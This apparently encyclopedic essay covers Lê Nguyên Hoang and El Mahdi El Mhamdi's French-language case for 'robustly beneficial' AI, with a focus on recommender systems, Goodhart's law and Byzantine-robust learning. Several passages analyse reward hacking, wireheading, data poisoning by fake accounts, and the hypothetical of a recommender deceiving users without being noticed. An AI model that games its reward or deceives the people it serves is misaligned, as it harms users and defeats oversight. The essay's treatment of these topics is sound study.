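# Lê Nguyên Hoang's influence on French-language AI safety discourse

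## The two researchers and their French-speaking audience

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician who explains mathematics and science in French on his YouTube channel, Science4All. El Mahdi El Mhamdi is a computer scientist who studies how machine learning can keep working when some of its data or components are bad. Since the late 2010s, the two have argued to French speakers that AI safety is urgent because the algorithms that pick videos and posts for very large numbers of people can already do serious harm. They call their goal "robustly beneficial" AI (*robustement bénéfique*), meaning AI that does good reliably, even with faulty data, attackers or disagreement over values.

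The two researchers' influence depends on both reach and uptake. Reach is the size of their audience, and uptake is documented use of their ideas by others, such as a researcher who changes topic or an official who borrows an argument. A seminar with a dozen students can lead to more uptake than a popular channel, which may lead to none.

### Four terms

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from present or future AI systems. AI alignment is the narrower problem of making an AI system pursue what people want from it rather than a flawed substitute. Developers usually use a substitute because they can't measure the real goal. Suppose each possible output *x* has a true worth to people, U(*x*), and a measured score, M(*x*), and the system searches for the *x* with the highest M. This is harmless as long as U and M rise and fall together. Where they diverge, a more powerful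 search gets better at finding outputs with high M and low U, so making the system more capable does not by itself fix the problem and can make it worse.

A recommender system is an algorithm that chooses which videos, posts or articles each user sees. A typical system predicts how the user will react to each of many candidates, such as whether she will click and how long she will watch, then ranks them by that prediction and displays the top few. Her reaction becomes training data for later predictions. If viewing time is the score, a video that keeps someone awake until three in the morning counts as a success, whatever that person thinks of it the next day. This kind of harm is a side effect that nobody designed the algorithm to cause. About 70% of the videos people watched on YouTube came from recommendations rather than direct searches, according to EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists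 draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* (2019). Both men then worked at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne.

The last term is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where effort or money does the most good. It is relevant because people in the movement took up AI risk early, mostly in English, and often focused on future systems more capable than any human.

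### What the French were discussing in 2018

AI was already a familiar subject in France when Hoang and El Mhamdi began to write about it. In 2018 Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered a report on French and European AI strategy that the prime minister had requested. In its foreword, available on the government information site Vie publique, Villani wrote that AI had become "omniprésent" in economic and social discussion.

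Military competition was another theme. In an article for the Paris foreign-policy institute Ifri, Noel (2018) pointed to China's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030 and to the two billion dollars the Pentagon had just given its research agency, DARPA. According to Noel, the money was partly meant to overcome American commanders' reluctance to trust algorithms. By contrast, Hoang and El Mhamdi would worry that hundreds of millions of people had already handed part of their attention to algorithms without much thought.

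These two texts show that some people discussed AI in French in terms of national strategy and military power before 2019, but they are too small a sample to show that nobody was discussing alignment.

### Two careers

Hoang entered École Polytechnique, the engineering school near Paris, in 2007. He took a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal, where his thesis won an award, and then held a postdoctoral post at MIT. He also won first prize in *Votre soutenance en 180 secondes*, a contest in which doctoral students explain their thesis in three minutes. From 2016 he worked at EPFL, where AMLD (2020), a machine learning conference, introduced him as a science communicator. A later biography, SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, also describes him as a researcher in the security of AI algorithms.

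After EPFL, Hoang worked in business and in associations. He co-founded Calicarpa, a company that sells training and advice on machine learning security, and Tournesol, a non-profit that builds its own recommender system. He sits on the AI ethics committee of the telecoms group Orange. Since 2026 he has been an assistant professor in the cybersecurity and cryptography team at Télécom Paris. His research topics there include how far malicious actors can poison recommendation systems and AI agents, and how to design algorithms that comply with democratic norms.

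For several years Hoang, the better-known of the two, had a university job explaining other people's science. That doesn't discredit what he said about AI safety, and he was already writing on the subject himself. His paper *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* dates from 2018. But his job helps explain what El Mhamdi contributed to the pair.

El Mhamdi wrote his doctorate on robust distributed learning in EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory, under Rachid Guerraoui. Large models learn on many machines at once, from many people's data. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, course slides from his fourth year, El Mhamdi (2019) gave the examples of the 16,000 computers needed to identify a cat in a 2012 experiment and the 3.9 billion internet users whose data are scattered across the globe. Each machine computes a correction to the model from its own share of the data. A central computer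 combines the corrections, normally by averaging them, and the process repeats.

Averaging lets one bad participant distort the whole model. If nine machines propose a correction of 1 and a tenth, broken or hostile, proposes 1,001, the average is 101. Guerraoui's group wanted methods that would survive this. EcoCloud's *Machine learning in the face of adversity* (2018) similarly presented his project's question as what happens if one "worker" or "peer" is compromised. Computer scientists call the worst case a Byzantine failure, meaning that the faulty machine may send anything, including whatever does the most damage. El Mhamdi's thesis proves that plain averaging is vulnerable to such failures and offers replacements. The best known, Krum, keeps the single proposal that lies closest to a large group of its neighbours. In the example above, it would return 1.

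A recommender system like YouTube's also learns from a crowd of participants it cannot vet, and a troll farm with a thousand fake accounts is equivalent to many copies of the tenth machine. Corrupting a learning system by feeding it false or malicious data is called data poisoning, and it is a recurring subject in both men's work.

El Mhamdi publicly defended his thesis (El Mhamdi, 2020) on 6 March 2020 before a jury that included Francis Bach, a leading French machine learning researcher, and Maurice Herlihy, a major figure in distributed computing. He later combined an assistant professorship at École Polytechnique with a research post at Google, according to *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, an undated Polytechnique Insights profile. In May 2026 he was a professor at École Polytechnique and was collaborating with Micah Goldblum of Columbia University and doctoral students from both institutions, according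 to École Polytechnique's *Strengthening international research in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* (2026).

Hoang's and El Mhamdi's published biographies do not cover how their collaboration began. In 2019 both belonged to EPFL's School of Computer and Communication Sciences, and Guerraoui worked closely with each of them, as El Mhamdi's supervisor and Hoang's co-author. Hoang's job also involved interviewing the school's researchers on camera, so the two would very likely have met.

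### Channels and books

Science4All started with mathematics and physics rather than AI, and had covered them for years before Hoang's book with El Mhamdi. In the undated page *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, Hoang describes launching it in April 2012 as a website where researchers and enthusiasts would share articles. Many friends promised to write for it but few did, so he wrote much of it himself. He later made videos for an English channel and a more popular French one. Early projects included a series on general relativity and a 2014 documentary about mathematics in the *classes préparatoires*, the intensive courses that prepare students for the entrance exams of France's elite schools.

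At EPFL Hoang ran two more channels, Wandida, for very short courses, and ZettaBytes, for interviews with the school's researchers.

Hoang and El Mhamdi's joint project closest to ordinary AI safety research was Robustly Beneficial, a podcast they made with a third host, Louis. It had an accompanying wiki and ran as a weekly reading group. In each episode, the hosts explained the key ideas of one paper or other text, pointed out its limits and suggested further questions. There were at least 23 episodes. The tenth discusses the coronavirus pandemic as a current event, and the twenty-third covers *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary from September 2020, as a recent release, so most of the series dates from 2020.

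The choice of texts reflects the two men's outlook. One week they discussed *AI Safety via Debate*, a proposal from the English-language alignment literature in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. In other weeks they discussed a study of how pro- and anti-vaccination views compete online, Google research on the long-term effects of what users see, contact tracing, autonomous weapons, and a Lausanne thesis on learning people's preferences from comparisons. Researchers who work on advanced AI and those who work on social media seldom read each other's work, but here the same three people discussed both as one subject, week after week.

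For an account of French-language influence the podcast has an awkward feature, which is that its titles and descriptions are in English. The books are a better guide to what French readers could find:

- *La formule du savoir* (in print by 2019), by Hoang alone, builds a whole philosophy of knowledge on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. CRC Press published the English version, *The Equation of Knowledge*.
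- *Le fabuleux chantier* (EDP Sciences, November 2019), by Hoang and El Mhamdi, makes the case for robustly beneficial AI. They launched it at EPFL on 28 November 2019.
- *Turing à la plage* (Dunod, 2020), by Guerraoui and Hoang, is a 217-page introduction to AI for the deckchair, from Alan Turing's first ideas to quantum computers.
- *La dictature des algorithmes* (Tallandier, 21 March 2024), by Hoang and Fourquet, is a 368-page attack on recommendation algorithms in the hands of multinationals and authoritarian states. Jean-Lou Fourquet is the co-author.
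- *Demain l'IA aux commandes* ("Tomorrow, AI in command") is a further co-written book, which Télécom Paris lists without date, publisher or co-author.

Only one title on this list bears El Mhamdi's name, and its English edition was repeatedly delayed. EPFL announced the translation for 2020, but El Mhamdi's profile from his time at Google still listed it as upcoming, under a new title that ended in "Robustly Beneficial Information" where the French has "intelligence artificielle". For at least some years, readers who didn't know French could get the podcast and the technical papers but not the book-length argument, which is one reason to look for the pair's influence among French speakers.

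Hoang has continued to publish with others. A press release from EUR ArTeC (2026), a French graduate school, lists him among the contributors to a collective volume on how to think about AI between blind fascination and irrational rejection. Most of the other contributors work in fields far from computer security. Anne Alombert and Yves Citton, for example, come from philosophy and literary studies.

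### How many people could have heard them

Science4All is the only outlet with several audience figures. AMLD reported over 165,000 subscribers in 2020. The other figures come from undated biographies, and their order here is a guess that assumes the channel grew. The SICT Doctoral School gives over 200,000 subscribers, Polytechnique Insights gives over 220,000, and My Podcast Data, a podcast directory, gives 240,000 and 19 million views. The last subscriber figure is about 45% higher than the first.

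In a study of French science video-makers, Blanchard (2025) observes that few of their channels pass a million subscribers, and that the genre stayed fairly small in France despite interest from the national and regional press. By that standard, Science4All is a solid specialist channel, with roughly a quarter of a million subscribers.

The figures cover every video on the channel, including those on relativity and mathematics, so its AI videos had drawn at most 19 million views by then, and possibly far fewer. Someone who subscribed for geometry in 2015 and never watched a video about algorithms counts the same as someone who watched every AI video. The figures also leave out people who came to the argument only through the books, a lecture or a newspaper, and they don't measure whether anyone changed their vocabulary, research or vote because of what they heard.

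## The case for "robustly beneficial" AI

Both halves of the phrase "robustly beneficial" predate Hoang and El Mhamdi, whose contribution was to emphasize "robustly". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already put the two words together. The first of the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI research, makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of the whole field, as Conn (2017) discusses in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

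"Beneficial" is a loose term, which Yudkowsky (2016), in *'Beneficial'*, defines for alignment researchers as whatever the speaker means by "really actually good". A system can meet that standard by luck, and "robustly" excludes such cases. Hoang (2018, revised 2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, lists what a system has to withstand: bugs, mistaken models of the world, biased data, unforeseen side effects, changed conditions after launch, deliberate attacks, tricks that earn a high score without doing the job, and uncertainty about morality itself. For example, a recommender is beneficial but not robustly so if it leads people to sound medical advice only because nobody has tried to game it yet.

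"Aligned" describes a system's goal and "beneficial" its effects. In an outline of their book, El Mhamdi and Hoang call alignment "nearly" necessary and sufficient for making powerful AI robustly beneficial. They also wanted researchers to restate ethical questions in computational terms. El Mhamdi complained to EPFL that computer scientists leave such dilemmas to ethicists, who return them as computer science problems. Meanwhile, the platform keeps ranking videos by whatever values its score contains, which is why the pair borrowed the phrase "philosophy with a deadline" from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

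### Three theses

In their 296-page book *Le fabuleux chantier*, Hoang and El Mhamdi (2019) argue that making AI beneficial is urgent, that it is a huge challenge, and that "all sorts of talents" should therefore get the best conditions to help. In an outline they posted to the Effective Altruism Forum shortly before the manuscript was due, they describe this last thesis as the real purpose of the book. Hoang (2020) argued for the urgency and difficulty again in *The fabulous endeavor*, a talk at the AMLD conference, using YouTube as the example.

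The argument for urgency starts from YouTube's influence. According to the outline, the site's 2 billion users watch over 1 billion hours of video a day, an average of about 30 minutes each. If the 70% of views that come from recommendations last as long as the others, the algorithm accounts for about 21 of those minutes, or 700 million hours a day across all users.

The 21 minutes measure exposure to the algorithm's choices rather than the effect of those choices, because without recommendations some people would have found the same videos by searching. But the premise holds even if only a tenth of the recommended time would otherwise have gone elsewhere, since the algorithm would still redirect 70 million hours of attention a day.

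### "AI (already) kills"

El Mhamdi and Hoang's next, much bolder premise is that "AI (already) kills", as an unintended side effect of maximizing attention. They base this on the spread of anti-vaccination content and the stigmatization of minorities in Myanmar.

For vaccines, this requires three causal links. Ranking by attention must have shown anti-vaccine videos to more people than some other feasible ranking would have. Some of those people must have refused a vaccine they would otherwise have accepted, for themselves or their children, and someone must have died as a result. The outline doesn't quantify any of these links. Hoang is more careful in his roadmap, where he writes that YouTube's recommender *might* suggest billions of such videos and so bring back deadly diseases.

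A platform could test the effect of its ranking by giving randomly chosen users a different one and comparing vaccination rates later, but the effects that matter here may be too small to detect that way. If the ranking turned one user in 100,000 against a vaccine, that would mean 20,000 refusals among 2 billion users, which could well lead to deaths. But if 5% of people refuse anyway, a standard trial would need about 7 billion people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A null result from a trial of ordinary size would therefore not rule out this harm, though the size of YouTube's audience isn't evidence of it. Researchers would do better to study each step between ranking and refusal separately, and to study the most exposed users, where effects should be larger.

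The ranking's effect is even harder to isolate in Myanmar, because people with their own motives wrote the hateful posts and committed the violence. One would have to separate what the ranking added from what users would have spread anyway, perhaps by comparing districts with similar tensions but different exposure.

The claim is plausible, but the authors stated it more confidently than their evidence allowed. A milder version has since become respectable in France. The Académie des technologies (2026) says recommendation algorithms help amplify "toxic" information, and the damage it describes is to trust, institutions and public debate.

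Hoang and his co-author originally wanted to call their book "AI kills", with a subtitle about the fabulous enterprise of making it robustly beneficial. They openly called "AI kills" clickbait and expected many people to abuse it, but trusted that they could explain it to a calm person in three minutes. Other effective altruists were already objecting, and the two agreed with their main worry, that the book might turn AI safety into a political fight without nuance. A commenter on the forum argued that a plainer title would attract fewer but better-informed readers. The two defended their choice at some length without persuading the commenters, then gave in, writing, "You (and others) have convinced us."

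Choosing a title for the attention it will attract is the sort of thing the book warns about. The episode is also a documented case of influence, though here effective altruists influenced Hoang and El Mhamdi. The verb still appears in a French summary, which says that badly processed information "tue" (kills). The catalogue entry containing the summary lists two other people's names, but the summary almost certainly describes this book, because it uses both *fabuleux chantier* and *robustement bénéfique*.

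### Two claims about the future

The rest of the case for urgency concerns the future. Chapter 4 argues that history's great upheavals, such as writing and printing, were advances in handling information, so machines that process information will disrupt societies too. Chapters 5 and 6 make claims that readers can check against later events.

Chapter 5 argues that nobody can greatly slow AI progress, because money, politics and the moral appeal of better medicine or energy all drive it forward, so concerned people should concentrate on making influential systems beneficial. Seven years later, some of the people driving that progress have asked for ways to slow it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief,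 Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Requests for a slowdown don't show that AI development has slowed. Companies that ask a government for one probably don't feel free to stop on their own, which is roughly what chapter 5 would lead one to expect. The forecast has held up so far. The advice attached to it looks weaker, because it treated slowing AI and making it beneficial as alternatives, while the people signing letters in 2026 seem to regard pacing as one way of making AI beneficial.

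Chapter 6 puts the probability of human-level AI by 2025 at 1% or more, based on expert surveys, the track record of expert predictions and some theory. If human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025, as most definitions would have it, that would be very weak evidence against the estimate. A 1% forecast already implies a 99% chance of that outcome, which is only about 1.01 times as likely if the true chance was zero. Even with a hundred independent and correct forecasts of 1%, there is about a 37% chance that none of the predicted events would happen. "At least 1%" is also only a lower bound, so it is a weaker claim than a precise estimate. But events can't do much to vindicate such a claim either, so its credibility depends on the surveys and arguments behind it.

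The authors thought a 1% chance was enough to be extremely worried, but added that the urgency thesis doesn't depend on it, so as not to lose readers who think human-level AI is a fantasy. *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), an Avis d'experts broadcast about the book, still describes superintelligence as a major issue for them, and they would continue to face the dispute over present and future risks.

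### Why it is hard

Suppose the managers of a video site sincerely want viewers to be better off. One viewer, Nadia, clicks on cat videos but wishes she watched more mathematics (the cats and mathematics are Hoang's example). How could the site still fail her?

In chapter 8, El Mhamdi and Hoang argue that anyone who wanted to switch the recommender off would first have to convince a large part of YouTube's board. They also suggest that an off switch may be a flaw, since a hacker or a drunk or blackmailed engineer could use it, though that seems a better argument for guarding the switch than for not having one.

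So the recommender stays on, and it needs a score. The site can't measure whether Nadia is better off, so it measures viewing time. Here it meets Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The book illustrates the law, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, later worked out some of the mathematics. They write

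M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is the true goal (the U of the previous section) and ξ is the error. Then they ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M.

Whether pushing the measure M higher serves the goal G depends on how often the error ξ is extreme. If G and ξ both follow a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that the top-scoring videos are still mostly good, and the correlation between M and G weakens very slowly as the site becomes more selective. If ξ follows a power law, under which extreme values are far more common, and G does not, the top of the ranking fills up with videos that are there because of error. Among those videos, M and G can become negatively correlated, so that pushing M higher harms G. The paper's rough rule for this case is that with an overall correlation of 0.9 between M and G, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive.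 Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A site that shows Nadia ten videos out of a million is selecting the top 0.001%.

The paper also simulates a video recommender, representing videos and tastes as numbers. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has shown. The designers underestimate this drift, treating the user's original taste as ten times more firmly anchored than it is. Their measure still has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. But the version that scores best on the measure scores 986 on the true goal, while the best version on that goal scores 56,539.

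El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that this is not compelling evidence about practice, and the scoring formula is another reason for caution. In a single round, a perfect match between video and taste earns 100,000 points, while a miss of 0.03 earns about 1,100. The formula therefore cuts scores drastically for small misses, which probably explains some of the collapse.

A fading correlation between a measure and its goal does not always mean harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, they find a "benign" case in which the correlation falls to zero while the goal keeps rising. In another example, where the largest errors tend to go with the worst outcomes, optimizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Which case describes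 YouTube is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy-tailed errors are in real applications. The platforms hold most of the data and may be reluctant to help. According to a footnote in the 2024 paper, Google stalled that paper while El Mhamdi worked there because it mentioned YouTube.

Suppose the managers stop measuring viewing time and instead ask Nadia after each video whether she was glad she watched. The recommender can then raise its score by gradually training her to be glad about whatever is easiest to supply. Computer scientists call this reward hacking. In the extreme case, wireheading, a system takes over the mechanism that computes its reward. In chapter 14, the authors propose designing rewards that give the system a reason to protect and improve that mechanism. In his roadmap, Hoang suggests, for example, making the reward higher when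 the data are reliable and lower when the system is unsure about the state of the world. He admits that how to do this is an open problem. For example, a recommender rewarded for certainty could raise its reward by steering Nadia into predictable habits.

Nadia prefers cat videos, but her volition, what she would want to want, is mathematics. The idea of volition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought better. To measure it, Hoang suggests assuming that people's considered answers lie closer to their volitions than their clicks do. The site could show Nadia pairs of videos and ask which one it should recommend. In a standard model, each video *i* has a hidden value θᵢ for her, and she picks *i* over *j* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). A gap of 2 between the values means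 she picks the higher-valued video about 88% of the time, and the site can estimate the values from her choices. Tournesol would later try to collect judgments of this kind.

Hoang goes further and would consult "better" versions of ourselves, arguing that earlier generations were wrong about slavery and ours is surely wrong about something. He concedes that people may find their better selves' judgments repellent.

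This is the most worrying step in the argument. If Nadia objects to her recommendations, the site can always dismiss her objection on the grounds that a wiser Nadia would not object, so her objection no longer corrects anything.

Other viewers disagree with Nadia, so the site also has to combine their judgments. Hoang favours majority judgment, a voting method that usually takes the median score. If five viewers give a video 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the group's score is 6, and it would still be 6 if the last viewer answered 900. But one person's 5 may not mean the same as another's. Another difficulty is that a moderation algorithm with *d* yes-or-no settings has 2^*d* possible versions, far too many for a ballot, so researchers have proposed building a model of each voter and counting the models' predicted votes.

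Finally, some viewers are fake and some machines are broken, a problem that motivated El Mhamdi's thesis. The median helps here too, because fake accounts can't move a video's median score outside the range of honest opinion as long as they are in the minority. Rare mistakes also matter, because an algorithm that is right 99.9999% of the time still makes a thousand errors in a billion decisions, and attackers will look for them.

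The median's resistance to liars also makes it insensitive to minorities, as the Myanmar example shows. If most viewers enjoy a video that stigmatizes a minority, the median will hardly move even if the minority gives the video the lowest possible score. Majority judgment allows a different cut-off, such as the score that only the lowest tenth of votes fall below. That would protect the minority, but hostile accounts would then need little more than a tenth of the votes to give any video a low score.

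### Who should work on it

Besides urgency and difficulty, the third thesis requires that extra people be useful. One forum commenter doubted this, arguing that AI safety mostly needed academic talent in research and had little to gain from becoming a hot topic in corporations that do no AI research. The authors answered that targeted conversations are better but may not scale, and that some academics might respond to a public debate.

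They did try to give newcomers specific work. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki was to have fifteen pages on how different groups, including economists, journalists, physicists and medical doctors, could contribute, though most of the wiki was still unwritten at its launch. Hoang's roadmap divides alignment into five jobs: collecting data, working out the state of the world, judging how desirable that state is, setting rewards, and acting. He hopes that these are independent enough for specialists to tackle separately. The voting example gives some reason for doubt, because a philosopher might set the cut-off to protect minorities, while a security engineer would set the same cut-off to keep out fake accounts.

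## Whether recommendation algorithms belong to AI safety

In February 2020 Hoang wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the world's greatest priority was short-term alignment, his name for aligning systems already in mass use, above all recommender systems. He said this held whether or not readers feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Harm from present systems is part of AI safety by definition, so the dispute was mostly about whether people who worry about much more powerful AI should spend their time on recommender systems such as YouTube's.

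Hoang argued in February that nearly every good cause depends on what people know. An aligned recommender could suggest vaccination, effective charities, meat substitutes and lessons in probability to the viewers most likely to respond. Effective altruists already favoured these causes, though. A recommender that gradually leads a viewer to give up meat may do good, but it isn't obviously aligned with that viewer.

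His main numerical example was measles, which killed 140,000 people in 2018 according to the World Health Organization. He wrote that if better information had prevented only 10% of those deaths, it would still have saved tens of thousands of lives, but the correct figure is 14,000. The 10% is also an assumption, and at 1% the figure would be 1,400. Better recommendations could only have helped families who had access to the vaccine but turned it down or never thought to ask for it.

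### Reasons for people who fear superintelligence

*Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* (Grimes, 2020) invited forum users to discuss the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Hoang then gave three more abstract arguments that September.

One of Hoang's arguments uses the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's capability and its goal are independent, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be making paperclips. Hoang inferred that nobody should judge a maximizer harmless just because its task sounds trivial. He added that recommenders were probably the most sophisticated maximizers in existence, since companies had spent more money and computing power on them than on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. A commenter called Linch objected that a general AI can by construction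 do whatever a recommender can, so the case for fearing a general AI must be at least as strong. Hoang reworded his claim but kept the point about trivial tasks.

That point is sound, but it gives his argument limited support. The orthogonality thesis implies that a very capable system could have the goal of holding attention, but not that a system with that goal is likely to become very capable. Hoang based that second claim on spending on recommendation algorithms, which has since shifted toward the chatbots that Microsoft and Google were racing to release by 2023.

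In his second argument, he borrows Yudkowsky's warning that people may "conclude too early that they understand" AI. YouTube receives 500 hours of new video a minute, or about 82 years of video a day, so no one can see more than a small fraction of what its algorithm learns from. This is a good reason to let researchers study the algorithm, but not knowing what a system does isn't evidence that it is dangerous.

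Third, Hoang called recommenders a risk factor, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for something that makes catastrophe more likely without being one itself. For example, if everyone is following a political scandal during a deadly pandemic, fewer people work on the pandemic. Hoang calls the neglected subjects "mute news". In another comment, he described a more direct route: addictive videos anger viewers, anger raises international tension, and tension makes nuclear war slightly more likely. He conceded that the increase might not be dramatic. Estimating it would require knowing what people would watch otherwise, and newspapers often covered scandals long before YouTube.

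The argument that seems to have mattered most to Hoang was that work on recommendation algorithms could recruit and train people for AI alignment. He admitted in February that he cared about short-term alignment because he saw it as the most effective route to aligning far more capable AI. Under this argument, engineers and politicians who are unconcerned about superintelligence will listen to worries about YouTube, and what they learn may carry over. Under the username len.hoang.lnh, he called recommenders a "perfect practice playground" for alignment research, advocacy and policy. He thought they might even be harder to align than a general AI, because video-makers adapt to every change in the ranking and researchers have no general AI to help them.

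This last claim is in tension with the rest of the argument. Effective altruists usually rank causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, which is how much progress extra effort would produce. If aligning YouTube is harder than aligning a superintelligence, it is less tractable, which counts against putting it first.

### What the critics said

Several forum readers complained that Hoang had called his cause the greatest without comparing it with any other. He replied that information affects all the other causes, so the scale of his must be at least as large as theirs, and that few people were working on it. He was least sure about tractability. He thought a near-perfect recommender was far out of reach, but that many small improvements were probably available. His argument about scale fails because a small influence on every cause can matter less than a large influence on one.

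Another reader asked whether alignment was the bottleneck, since charities fighting poverty already have methods that work, and animal welfare groups might gain more from targeted advertising or corporate campaigns than from a reformed YouTube. Hoang answered that good videos about effective health programmes get few views, citing a Bill Gates video that had done worse than his climate videos. But perhaps viewers preferred the climate videos. Hoang also cited an experiment at Facebook, discussed below.

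One critic raised a more basic objection to a similar proposal by other people. If a recommender makes its owner money by holding attention, it is doing what the owner wants. The conflict is then between the company and the public, and the remedy is regulation or competition rather than alignment research. The critic also thought that alignment concerns systems that plan in unfamiliar situations, which recommenders mostly don't do.

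Hoang's comments address the part about incentives. He said that alignment researchers tend to picture a general AI as a system that *they* will get to design, when persuading the leading companies to align it may be just as hard. On that view, dealing with a harmful platform is practice for the political half of the problem. The problem also has a technical half, because even a well-meaning company has to choose a score for its algorithm to maximize. One way to separate the two is to ask which harms would stop if the company changed its mind. Those are problems of incentives, and the rest are problems of alignment in the narrow sense.

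In Grimes's thread, a commenter called ofer made a better case about planning than Hoang had. A social media company wants to keep its users for years, so it has a reason to search for strategies that take a long time to work. Its algorithm can show any post to any of billions of people, and the company might not notice if it began to deceive them. These features make the algorithm resemble the systems that alignment researchers fear, regardless of its effect on vaccination rates.

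### What feeds do to people

Most of Hoang's case depends on his premise that repeated exposure strongly affects beliefs, preferences and habits. When asked for evidence, he said that in 2013 Facebook had removed 10% of negative posts from some users' feeds and 10% of positive posts from others'. After a week, he said, the first group posted more positive content and the second posted more negative content. He stressed that the intervention was minimal.

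Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, describe a one-week experiment on 689,003 users in January 2012. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the feed was viewed. A second group lost negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Since 46.8% of posts contained a positive word, a user in the first group with a 90% chance of omission lost about 42% of the feed.

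The effects were tiny. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per ten thousand. Hiding negative posts had opposite effects of about the same size. The largest difference was a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If both groups followed bell curves, a random control user would have written a more positive week of posts than a random treated user about 50.6% of the time.

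Hoang reasoned that if such a slight change to Facebook's feed had an effect, a redesigned feed could do far more. But the change was substantial for many users, and its effect was barely visible, which weakens his inference. The experiment also counted emotional words, which are poor evidence of moods and no evidence of beliefs. The users hadn't knowingly volunteered, and the journal's editor, Verma, worried in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's methods may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

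Later researchers found ways to test feeds on volunteers without a platform's help. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In three of them, participants stated their views on gun control or the minimum wage and came back a week later to watch up to five videos. After each video, the site offered four more. For some participants, three of the four shared the slant of the video they had just seen, and for others the split was even. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos and made some sequences steadily more extreme.

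Liu and colleagues found that slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but detected no substantial effect on political attitudes. This seriously weakens the popular claim that YouTube radicalizes people en masse. It matters less for Hoang's argument because he was mainly worried about years of exposure, and each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers say they can't rule out long-term effects, effects on a few vulnerable viewers, or harm from earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm.

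An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 finished the study. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added them to others' for a week.

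Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The peer-reviewed version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), also reports shifts of more than 2 points. The researchers equate this one-week change with about three years of the rise in American partisan hostility. But the plausible range for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it is unknown whether the change lasted. By then, the changes in anger and sadness seen while people scrolled were no longer detectable.

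The two recent results are compatible. Liu and colleagues varied which side the videos took and measured opinions after half an hour, whereas Piccardi and colleagues varied how hostile the posts were and measured feelings after a week. A feed may well make people dislike their political opponents a little more without changing their views on guns.

The X experiment also bears on the argument about incentives. Demoting hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts overall attracted more than other posts. A larger study might find a cost to the company, but if that cost is too small for this experiment to detect, a platform could reduce the harm without losing much revenue, and its interests conflict less with the public's than Hoang or his critics supposed.

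The evidence supports a modest version of Hoang's premise, that feeds shift people's feelings somewhat within days and might do more over years. That makes recommendation algorithms a reasonable subject for AI safety research, but it falls well short of making them the greatest priority.

### From side effects to attackers

In 2019 Hoang and El Mhamdi mostly described unintended harm from a badly chosen score. Their book was friendly to technology companies. According to Hoang's forum comments, they urged firms like Google and Facebook to organize the discussion of AI ethics (chapter 7) and gave a "compelling argument" that fighting AI progress is morally wrong (chapter 5). Hoang added that the opposite argument was equally compelling for anyone worried about powerful AI.

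After 2020 the emphasis moved to people who exploit or own the algorithms. *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, a LessWrong post that continues this line of thought, calls recommenders an "existential risk amplifier" through, among other things, weaker democratic institutions, mistrust and propaganda. *La dictature des algorithmes* and Hoang's current research on poisoning belong to this later phase. The title of *Demain l'IA aux commandes* also raises the question of who is in charge.

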